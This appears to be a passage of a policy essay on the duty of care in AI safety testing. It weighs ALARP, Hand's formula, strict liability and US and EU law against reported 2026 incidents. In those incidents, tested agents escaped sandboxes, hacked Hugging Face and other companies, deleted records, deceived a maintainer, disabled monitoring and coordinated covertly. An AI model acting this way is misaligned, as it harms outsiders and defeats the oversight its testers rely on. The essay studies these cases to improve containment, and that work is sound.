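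A precaution can also move a risk elsewhere. HSE gives the example of a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes out over the neighbours, and it subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the fan's benefit. Isolating an AI test could likewise move risk to the public if it produces a misleading result that leads to a careless release. The tester should subtract that risk from the benefit of isolation.

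ALARP applies alongside limits on the risk itself. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an activity is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Below 1 in a million, inspectors usually ask for further improvements only if they are reasonably practicable. Under a separate limit for disasters, a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

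An AI test could fall well within the first limit and still far exceed the second. Suppose a programme of tests had a 1% chance each year of killing 50 people in a country of 60 million, perhaps by disabling hospital computers. Each person's added risk would be trivial, about 1 in 120 million a year, but the chance of the accident would be 50 times the limit for an industrial site. The limit for disasters is the more useful guide for AI testers, because an agent on the internet can expose many people to a small risk each. However, HSE warns that its figure may not suit other kinds of hazard.

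The legal duty covers health, safety and welfare, so it doesn't protect a company from losing its data. Applying ALARP to such losses is a moral argument by analogy. The argument seems good because, although property matters less than life, anyone who endangers a stranger's property should also have to explain why they didn't take a cheap precaution.

### Judge Hand and the barge

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug checked her mooring lines and then cast off another line to reach a different barge. Soon afterwards, the *Anna C* broke loose, along with five barges tied outside her, and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat. But her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody knew she was leaking, and she sank.

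Her owner sued, and the court had to decide whether the owner was also at fault for leaving her unattended. Judge Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reasoned that the duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of the precaution (*B*). An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so careless handling of the barges was to be expected. He also accepted that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. But this one had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse, and Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

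### Where the standards diverge

Suppose a monitor costs $3 million a year and prevents $2 million of expected harm. Under Hand's rule, a tester may leave it out, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. Under ALARP, the tester would probably have to install it, since a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. Both standards would require the monitor if it cost $1 million, and neither would if it cost $200 million.

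Hand's test and the ALARP duty also differ when nobody is hurt. Hand was deciding how to divide a loss that had already occurred. British law on risks to the public covers the possibility of danger, as the Court of Appeal held in 1993 in a case against the trustees of the Science Museum. A tester could therefore fail an ALARP duty even if every agent behaved well.

Under Hand's formula, one accident that kills ten people also counts the same as ten accidents that each kill one, whereas HSE gives the single accident more weight because the public fears it more. The formula also has no upper limit on risk, so a big enough saving could justify any danger.

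An economist might object that spending $3 million to prevent $2 million of harm wastes $1 million that could have prevented more harm elsewhere. This is a good objection if the tester would spend the money that way. If not, the tester keeps the savings while outsiders, most of whom never agreed to this, still face the danger. Hand's rule suits an owner protecting its own barge better than a developer endangering strangers, because the barge owner both pays for the attendant and suffers the loss if the barge sinks.

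Estimates of AI risk are also likely to leave something out. HSE gives this as a reason to spend more on precautions than their calculated benefit, since a mistake about a serious hazard does more harm than a mistake about a minor one. ALARP is therefore the better moral standard for tests that could hurt outsiders, and Hand's rule is the minimum. A tester who leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent meets neither standard.

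### What a year of testing might cost outsiders

The figures in this example are invented, except for the rate at which runs reach outsiders, which comes from Anthropic's July review. A developer carries out 100,000 runs a year, and one in 23,500 reaches an outsider. Each run that reaches an outsider costs them $500,000. On average, about 4.3 runs a year do so, causing about $2.1 million in losses.

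Each run also has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a $10 billion loss, perhaps because the agent releases a program that spreads through thousands of companies. This adds

100,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × $10 billion = $100 million

a year. The total is about $102 million, and 98% of it comes from an event that has only a 1% chance of happening in any year.

Suppose the developer could halve both kinds of loss with live monitoring that costs $5 million a year. The monitoring would save about $1.1 million in losses from common incidents alone. On that figure, Hand's rule would not require it, and even under ALARP the developer could argue that it cost too much. Including the rare loss raises the saving to about $51 million, and both standards would then clearly require the monitoring.

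The result depends heavily on the probability of that loss:

| Chance of a $10 billion loss per run | Expected loss per year from this cause | Most that Hand's rule could require for halving all losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $1 billion | $501 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 million | $51 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $10 million | $6.1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $1 million | $1.6 million |

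Nobody knows which row is right. The developer would need about 30 million independent runs without such a loss to show by trial alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below one in 10 million. At 100,000 runs a year, that would take 300 years, and the developer would replace its models many times in that time.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing close to a $10 billion loss. A developer might point to this result, but many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, and a search of past records is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do. If the transcripts had all been comparable runs, the chance of such a loss would be below about one in 160 million per run, and the expected loss from this cause would be below about $6 million a year.

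Losses from the common incidents are easier to estimate, though still uncertain. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company, so it may be wrong to count a separate loss for each, but even halving the $2.1 million would barely change the total.

### Deciding without the probability

HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for rare events with severe consequences, and the example depends on an estimate for an event of this kind. When the evidence is this poor, HSE sometimes takes a precautionary approach and pays more attention to how bad the harm could be than to how likely it is.

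For an AI tester, that means looking first for precautions that limit the worst possible loss. If the test machines have no link to outside networks, a program the agent writes can't spread through thousands of companies, so it matters much less whether the original chance was one in a million or one in a billion. Running fewer agents at once also helps. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* says that OpenAI had often run several tests at the same time, at high speed, and that employees struggled to keep up with the data.

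Precaution can go too far, because anyone can imagine a tiny chance of an enormous loss. A critic could claim that a written chemistry test has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilisation, and no tester could prove otherwise. Critics should therefore have to describe a believable route from the test to the harm. Similarly, under HSE's approach, an organisation need only consider hazards that are reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, although an unlikely event such as an earthquake may count if its consequences are serious enough.

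A test in which a model writes answers for trained readers has no obvious way to cause a $10 billion loss, but a test that gives a hacking agent internet access does. Claude Mythos 5 has already uploaded a malicious package that ran on strangers' computers. That package did limited damage, but a later one might copy itself to other computers.

Sometimes a tester should refuse to run a test. HSE recognises that some consequences may be too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. It also cites dangerous materials that Britain has banned because nobody could be confident of controlling them, such as 2-naphthylamine, a cancer-causing chemical, and certain lead glazes for pottery. The bans were easier to justify because manufacturers had alternatives.

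Simulation often gives AI testers an alternative too. The decision is harder if only a test on the open internet would work, because refusing to run it leaves something about the model unknown. A developer can then hold back the release. An institute can't, but it can tell the developer and the public which question it couldn't answer.

### When the duty begins

HSE expects organisations to consider the risks over a project's whole life, starting with the choice of design. It usually costs more to add a safety system to a finished factory than to include it in the plans, so HSE accepts that an old factory may stay more dangerous than a new one.

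That allowance would be too generous to an AI developer that recently filled its research network with shared services and then found it expensive to isolate its tests, because the developer made isolation expensive by putting it off. Anyone building such a network now, after the incidents of 2026, has even less excuse.

For an institute that tests other people's models, the duty begins when it designs the test and decides whether the agent needs the internet, what the scope is and whether the task has a solution. A developer has to start earlier, because training affects how dangerous the test will be. OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and to work with others. Those traits are useful at work but made the agents harder to contain. Some of the agents were looking for a way to get online during training, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

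It is less clear whether the duty extends to the decision to build the model. ALARP mostly doesn't cover whether a business should exist. HSE says that if an organisation can't achieve its basic purpose without a dangerous design, HSE could not reject the design outright and could only ask the organisation to reduce its risks, though it expects such cases to be rare. Under Hand's formula, not building the model could count as a precaution, and the burden would be all the benefits lost. But a court deciding who pays for one accident is poorly placed to estimate those benefits.

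Deciding whether to build the model at all therefore requires the wider comparison of harms and benefits. But a developer that goes ahead knows it will have to test the model, so it should plan and pay for the containment before training begins. It can't plan for every surprise, and few people would have predicted a message board with 1,200 agents on it. But anyone training a model to hack could foresee that the model would need a stronger sandbox.

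### Sharing the work with a contractor

Anthropic acknowledged that it and its contractor, Irregular, could have checked the internet connection and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

That is the right attitude, because if the duty passed to the contractor with the work, developers would have a reason to outsource their most dangerous tests. Anthropic chose the contractor, supplied the models and wanted the results. But Irregular also had a duty, because HSE places responsibility on whoever creates a risk or can reduce it, and both companies could have tested the connection.

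Hand ruled on a similar arrangement. One of the men who checked the *Anna C*'s lines worked for the tug's owner, and the other worked for the company that had hired the tug. Hand held both employers liable and found that sharing the decision excused neither man. If each had relied on the other to check the lines, nobody might have checked them, which is roughly what happened with Anthropic's internet connection.

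Anthropic has since given outside testers stricter rules for models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that testers must keep these models offline by default, check the systems before a test and watch the model throughout. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that they must confirm whether tasks are impossible. The rules are useful, but Anthropic still has to check that testers follow them.

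ITPro also reports that Irregular was the outside testing firm in incidents involving OpenAI and Meta. A contractor with several clients may be the first to notice a fault they share, so it should warn all of them when it does.

### Victims with weak passwords

Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems partly by using weak passwords and access points that required no login. A developer might say these companies should have protected themselves better.

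Hand separated the collision damage from the loss caused by the sinking, which such an argument tends to combine. The *Anna C*'s attendant could not have stopped her from drifting, because the tug's men would have ignored him, so her owner recovered the collision damage in full. But the attendant could have called for help before she sank, so the owner bore one third of that further loss. The tug's owner and the company that had hired the tug bore a third each.

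By the same reasoning, a company that ignores a clear warning after a break-in might have to bear some of the later damage. A weak password is a harder case, because a stronger one might have prevented the break-in. A court might reduce the company's compensation for that, but the tester would still have been wrong to let the agent reach the company.

Weak passwords are common, so a tester should expect some outsiders to have them. HSE asks organisations to plan for foreseeable behaviour and for the most exposed people, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest a chemical plant. Prevention would also have been much easier for Anthropic and Irregular, who could have protected everyone by correcting one setting, than for thousands of companies, which would have had to strengthen their own systems against a test they knew nothing about.

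### Agents that ignore instructions

A developer might also argue that the agent did something other than what it was told to do. This would be a fair excuse if nobody could have expected the agent to do that. Hand cites an earlier case, *The East Indian*, in which a boat's attendant went ashore for breakfast. While he was away, dockworkers cast off some of the lines and the boat drifted into another vessel. The court blamed the attendant for leaving, because he must have known that the dockworkers were apt to cast off lines.

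AI testers in the summer of 2026 had similar knowledge. UK AISI had found cheating in all its hacking tests before its agents began contacting strangers. It had never seen an agent try to deceive real people in this way, so it deserves less blame for missing that danger. But it had good reason to expect agents to use methods it hadn't intended. UK AISI now says that containment should not depend on a model obeying its limits.

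The tester also has no one else to pass the duty to. An employer can share the blame with an employee who breaks the rules, because the employee understood them and can answer for breaking them. An AI model can't pay for the damage or repair it, so if its disobedience ended the tester's duty, the victim would have nobody to turn to. Whether a tester who took every reasonable precaution should still pay is a separate question about liability without fault.

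### A judgement that went out of date

UK AISI once decided that the benefits of open internet access justified the risk. That may have been correct for the models of the time, since a weak agent with internet access might waste a stranger's time but would rarely break into anything. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The admission is important because the institute's test could become more dangerous without being changed. Stronger models raised both the probability of harm and the size of the possible loss, so a precaution that had once been too burdensome became justified. HSE requires regular reviews of tolerable risks for this reason. New evidence can also justify relaxing a precaution if it shows that the danger is smaller than people thought.

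UK AISI had published some of the evidence it needed in May 2026, when its research found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months. If the doubling time were four months, the length would grow eightfold in a year. Risk may not rise as fast, but reviewing precautions once a year would be too slow. Testers should review them whenever they get a stronger model, give an agent new access or find that an agent has broken the rules.

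In its defence, the institute notes that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests. Hand was willing to follow custom on whether a barge needed an attendant at night, but he also cited an 1843 case in which a ship's owners were liable despite following the custom of the harbour. HSE is firmer and warns that a practice the whole industry follows may still not reduce risk enough. Common practice makes UK AISI's mistake easier to understand, but the other testers were relying on the same outdated judgement.

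### The pauses of 2026

If a tester discovers that a risk is much greater than expected, the only adequate precaution may be to stop. A stopping rule sets out in advance what will halt the work and what must happen before it resumes. Three organisations halted some of their work after the incidents of July 2026:

| Organisation | What it halted | What it changed | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
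| Anthropic | All hacking tests on 23 July, and later some riskier training exercises | It added a program that blocks escape attempts and set rules for outside testers | Internal tests after a brief halt and external tests by 31 August, with some training still on hold |
| OpenAI | Research work in which its strongest models might run code, then some training for two weeks | It strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring | Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August |
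| UK AISI | Its riskiest hacking tests | It restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test designs | Most testing, in the week of 1 October |

The details about UK AISI come from its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes Anthropic's new program, which blocks suspicious actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

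Most of these halts were decisions made after something had gone wrong. OpenAI came closest to following an existing rule on 7 August, when it stopped any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, a step it said followed from its earlier Preparedness Framework. A rule made in advance would have been most useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI has since made such a rule, which limits the review of serious alerts to 30 minutes.

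A pause reduces risk only if something changes before the work resumes. If a developer halts 10,000 runs for a month, then resumes them under the same conditions, outsiders face the same danger later. The changes also have to work. Reuters reports that OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about one of their main remedies, monitoring a model's written reasoning, because a model may not write down its plan to break a rule.

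Lost time counts as a cost under ALARP, but HSE expects organisations to keep it low, for example by making repairs during planned maintenance. Developers can similarly use a pause to do other necessary work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety.

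The main objection to pausing tests is that a developer may have to guess whether a model has a dangerous ability until testing resumes. While testers repair their sandboxes, customers may already be using the model, and criminals remain active.

How serious a pause in testing is depends on what else the developer pauses. If the developer also holds back the release until the tests resume, the missing result can't lead to a careless release, and the main drawback is the delay. If it releases the model anyway, the public loses the protection that the tests were supposed to provide. Reuters describes OpenAI's August pause as a two-week pause in testing, while OpenAI's statement refers to training. The difference matters because pausing training slows the arrival of new dangers, whereas pausing tests alone makes those dangers harder to detect without slowing them.

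UK AISI can't delay a release, so it loses more knowledge from a long pause than a developer would. But it can stop the dangerous version of a test and continue with safer ones. It published its simulations of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks on 28 September, three days before it announced that most testing could resume. OpenAI likewise continued small training runs and tests to check its new protections.

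## Who checks the tester, who is told, and who pays?

The organisations that halted tests in 2026 mostly decided for themselves when to stop and restart. OpenAI says its own staff judge whether a model is safe enough for the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The law may add an outside check, depending on the country and on whether the developer has released the model yet.

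### European law

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market or into service, but it still covers "testing in real world conditions".

That exception probably doesn't cover a hacking agent with open internet access. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Testers who want to know how much damage a model could do usually aren't trying it for its intended purpose or checking that it meets those requirements. The detailed rules were also written for particular high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants.

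Those rules would suit many AI safety tests. The developer must get a national authority to approve its plan, finish within six months unless it gets an extension, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. It also remains liable for any damage. If UK AISI had needed such approval in July 2026, the reviewer might have asked why the agents needed the open internet. The rules also require participants' informed consent, but the maintainer the agent tried to deceive was not a participant.

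The Act places separate duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including reporting serious incidents, but these duties mainly concern models on the European market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

### State laws in America

Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) summarises three state laws. California requires leading developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

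California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone is killed or physically injured. Deception can count without an injury if a model uses it to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

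This exception is reasonable for a simulation in which testers try to make a model lie. It would be a poor reason to keep quiet about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not designed its test to make agents escape. But nobody was physically injured in the attack, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report such an incident. The report also goes to the state's emergency services office, so a developer could obey the law without telling the victim.

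Older laws do little to fill this gap. Hacking laws generally punish people who mean to break in, and nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or UK AISI appears to have meant to. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify people, and in these cases that organisation was often the victim.

### Washington's voluntary system

In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that, under the order, the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the framework by August but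 kept it confidential. Companies don't have to say whether they took part. The technical advice on containment from the three US agencies and the Australian government is voluntary too.

The American body that would do much of the checking is weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politicians mute its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

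Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules:

| Bill | What it would do | Would it make tests before release safer? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | License independent organisations to assess developers, and let the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the assessors examine how a developer tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, and let the government order them to do so | Only by helping to stop a test that has gone wrong |
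| Secure AI Development Act | Require a review by the National Security Agency (NSA), with penalties | Not directly, as its purpose is to review the model |
| American AI Security Act | Require an NSA review of about 30 days before release | Not directly, for the same reason |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the Secure AI Development Act, which Senator Warner introduced.

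Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would let the government act if an AI system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. The government could also act if an AI system's unintended conduct killed ten people or did $100 million of damage. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

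The bill may still miss the most dangerous tests. As Anadolu Agency describes it, the bill applies to a company that offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not cover an internal research model, which has no outside users and earns nothing. The sponsors could fix this by covering every powerful model that a large developer runs. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that the bill would also require companies to report serious failures. That duty would be most useful if it explicitly included failures during tests, since such failures prompted the bill.

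Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that such rules can create a "false baseline of safety" because companies do only the legal minimum. That can happen, but there was no federal minimum in the summer of 2026.

None of these bills had become law by December, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that compulsory incident reporting and kill switches might win enough bipartisan support in the next Congress to override a presidential veto. An override is far from certain, since it would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

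### How long the victims waited

A tester can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't noticed, so the time it takes to notice is the minimum time victims wait to hear from it.

| Incident | Harmful activity began | Tester realised | Shortest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| UK AISI's test with open internet access | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
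| Anthropic's earliest known case | January | August | About 7 months |

The shorter times had little to do with good planning, since neither tester had monitoring designed to catch such an incident. Anthropic found its three other cases within a day of starting to look, so it could have found them much sooner.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before it found out who had attacked it. By then it had also traced about 17,600 automated actions. A company in that position has to assume that a criminal has its passwords and may sell them. If the tester had called early, it could have told Hugging Face what the agents were after, where they had put the stolen material and whether they were still running.

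The public waited longer for some of the facts. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, but the company first described this at a security conference on 5 August, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. In September, weeks after its original account of the incident, Anthropic first reported that one of its models had deleted a company's records.

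A tester can send a short warning as soon as it has good reason to think an agent has entered someone's systems, and correct the details once it has had time to establish the facts. It needs good reason because a false alarm would waste a stranger's time. It could also keep a record of the internet addresses its tests use, and publish a telephone number for anyone who sees suspicious activity from them. Then a victim could find the tester even if the tester hadn't noticed the intrusion.

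California alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This fourth incident doesn't belong in the comparison because it isn't clear that it happened in a safety test rather than in training or ordinary use. The Australians would have the same interest in a quick warning either way.

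### Who investigates afterwards

The best outside account of the Hugging Face attack is by METR and a Redwood researcher, a team of three who had six days at OpenAI. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports, so this one was preliminary.

METR wants developers to log every serious case of an agent acting against its users' or developers' intentions. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases. The investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were on, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training.

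This requires much more access than reading transcripts. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Training versions of a model without certain data, to see whether the behaviour disappears, would also help. That would be expensive, so it makes sense only for the worst incidents.

No law required OpenAI to give outsiders access. METR also depends on the industry's goodwill for its other work. In May, it published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. For that report, it used internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An investigator that embarrasses a company may not get such access again.

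There is little sign that this made METR timid. It contradicted OpenAI on why the agents attacked, and later reported weaknesses in the company's monitoring. But a company that expected harsher findings could have refused the visit. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Cantwell's proposed framework would remove that choice by requiring developers to give qualified auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents.

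American aviation offers a way to get candid answers. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, also investigates air accidents, and federal law forbids people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. They can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. An investigator of AI accidents whose reports had the same protection could ask engineers what went wrong without collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

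### Paying without being at fault

If an AI agent deletes someone's records during a test, that person will usually need to show that the tester was careless to claim compensation. If the tester took every reasonable precaution, the person whose records were deleted bears the loss. For some dangerous activities, English and American courts don't require proof of carelessness.

The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 House of Lords decision. Mill owners in Lancashire hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the contractors failed to seal disused mine shafts beneath it. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owners had not been careless themselves, but they had to pay for the damage. In the lower court, Justice Blackburn had said that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes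 must keep it in "at his peril".

The reasoning fits Anthropic's incidents well, since a contractor built the tests and something dangerous got out, but later judges narrowed the rule. In 1946, the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector hurt in a munitions factory explosion because nothing had escaped from the premises. In 2003, it confirmed that the rule protects only interests in land. A company that loses passwords and source code would therefore struggle to rely on the rule in England.

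American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its current version imposes liability without fault, also called strict liability, on an activity that meets two conditions:

- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care
- it is not in common use

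Blasting with explosives is the standard example. In 1967, a California court applied the same idea to a company that had test-fired a large rocket motor on the ground, causing vibrations that damaged a neighbour's well. The court saw no reason why the neighbour should bear the cost of the company's experiment.

Testing powerful hacking agents is certainly not a common activity. Whether it is dangerous even with reasonable care depends on the test. In 1990, a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a chemical leak from a railway car because ordinary care would have prevented it. Anthropic's incidents look similar, since checking the internet connection would have prevented them. OpenAI's case is a better candidate for strict liability because its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, although OpenAI had also ignored warnings.

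The words "physical harm" are a bigger obstacle. They cover injured people and damaged objects, but not stolen passwords. Courts or legislators would have to extend the rule before it could help most of the outsiders harmed in 2026. The rule might already apply if an agent disabled a hospital's equipment.

### The case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, because developers don't yet know how to make it safe by taking reasonable care. The argument applies at least as well to testing the same models with their safeguards off.

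Part of the case for strict liability is fairness. The developer chose to run the test and hopes to gain from it, while the victim did neither. The other part is incentives, especially how many tests people run. Suppose each run does $500 of harm to outsiders on average, even after every reasonable precaution. A developer that is liable only for carelessness pays nothing, so it has no financial reason to drop a run that is worth $100 to it. Under strict liability, the run has an expected cost to the developer of $500, so it drops the run. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about accidents in general in 1980.

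Strict liability has less effect on the worst accidents, because no company can pay damages greater than its own wealth. Weil therefore wanted developers to carry insurance, and courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked causing more harm than it could pay for.

The invented year of testing in the previous section shows how this could work. The developer had a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. If it could pay only $1 billion, outsiders would bear the other $9 billion, an expected loss of $90 million a year. The developer also caused about 4.3 smaller incidents a year. A court would have to add about $21 million to the damages for each one to make the developer bear the full risk.

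The loss in each incident was $500,000, so the punitive damages would be more than 40 times as large. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Nobody knows whether the chance of the catastrophe is 1%, and if it were a tenth of that, the punitive damages should be only about $2 million. Weil's proposal has the right aim, but courts would find it hard to calculate the amount. Compulsory insurance has the same difficulty, although an insurer at least risks its own money if it guesses wrong.

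### Would liability discourage tests or honesty?

A tester who has to pay for accidents may run fewer tests. That is partly the purpose, but it can go too far, because much of a test's benefit goes to other people. When UK AISI publishes a finding, every developer can use it. If the institute had to pay for all the harm its tests caused but received only part of the benefit, it might skip tests that were worth running.

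This worry applies mostly to tests with open internet access. A sealed test would rarely lead to a claim, so strict liability would cost its operator almost nothing and would encourage testers to seal their tests, which they should do anyway. But if strict liability applies to tests, it should also apply to releases. Otherwise, a developer could save money by releasing a model without testing it.

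Liability could also discourage honesty, because a developer that expects to be sued has a reason to keep quiet about an incident its victims haven't noticed.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. No court has ruled on either claim.

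Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also uses OpenAI's reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that stronger models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had found. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to look for such problems in its own models.

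Hiding an incident should be more expensive than reporting it. A law could require testers to tell victims promptly, impose heavy penalties for hiding an incident, and reduce the penalties for anyone who reports one early. Strict liability might even help a little, because a developer that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less reason to hide how an accident happened, though it still has a reason to hide that it happened.

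The California case may do little for the victims, because the penalties the state wants would go to the government. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how the company tests would probably matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to force OpenAI to use monitoring and secure test environments.

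### Relief for supervised tests

Some people would instead reduce liability for developers that accept supervision. An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified its model. A similar defence could protect developers from ruinous claims over a test if they let a regulator observe it.

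The EU's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", which here means supervised schemes for trying out new systems, not computing environments. If something goes wrong, a developer that has followed the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith doesn't face fines under the Act, but it still has to compensate outsiders for harm under ordinary law.

The European version is fairer. Supervision may make an accident less likely, but it doesn't restore a victim's records, and the victim had no part in the agreement between the developer and the regulator. If a government thinks a test is so valuable that the developer should not have to pay for accidents, the government should pay for them itself.

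A shared fund could also compensate people harmed by testing. Since 1988, the United States has taxed childhood vaccines and used the money to compensate people injured by them, without requiring proof that the maker was at fault. In the invented year of testing, ordinary incidents cost outsiders about $2.1 million over 100,000 runs, so a charge of about $21 a run would cover them. A flat charge would be unfair to careful testers, so the charge should be close to zero for tests that use only written questions and much higher for tests of agents with internet access.

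### Hazard levels and resident examiners

Compensation comes after the harm, but *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, sets out a way for the US government to act earlier. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

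Biosafety levels work because scientists usually know which microbe they are handling. AI testers often run a test to find out how dangerous a model is, so they must choose the safeguards before they have the result. A cautious rule would place every new model at the highest plausible level and move it down as evidence came in. The level should also depend on the test, since tools and an internet connection make the same model much more dangerous.

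The framework would also place federal examiners inside the leading companies, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during a model's development. The framework's liability proposals are narrower, covering only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. They would penalise companies that knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems. Liability would depend on fault, so a company that had been honest and careful would not have to pay.

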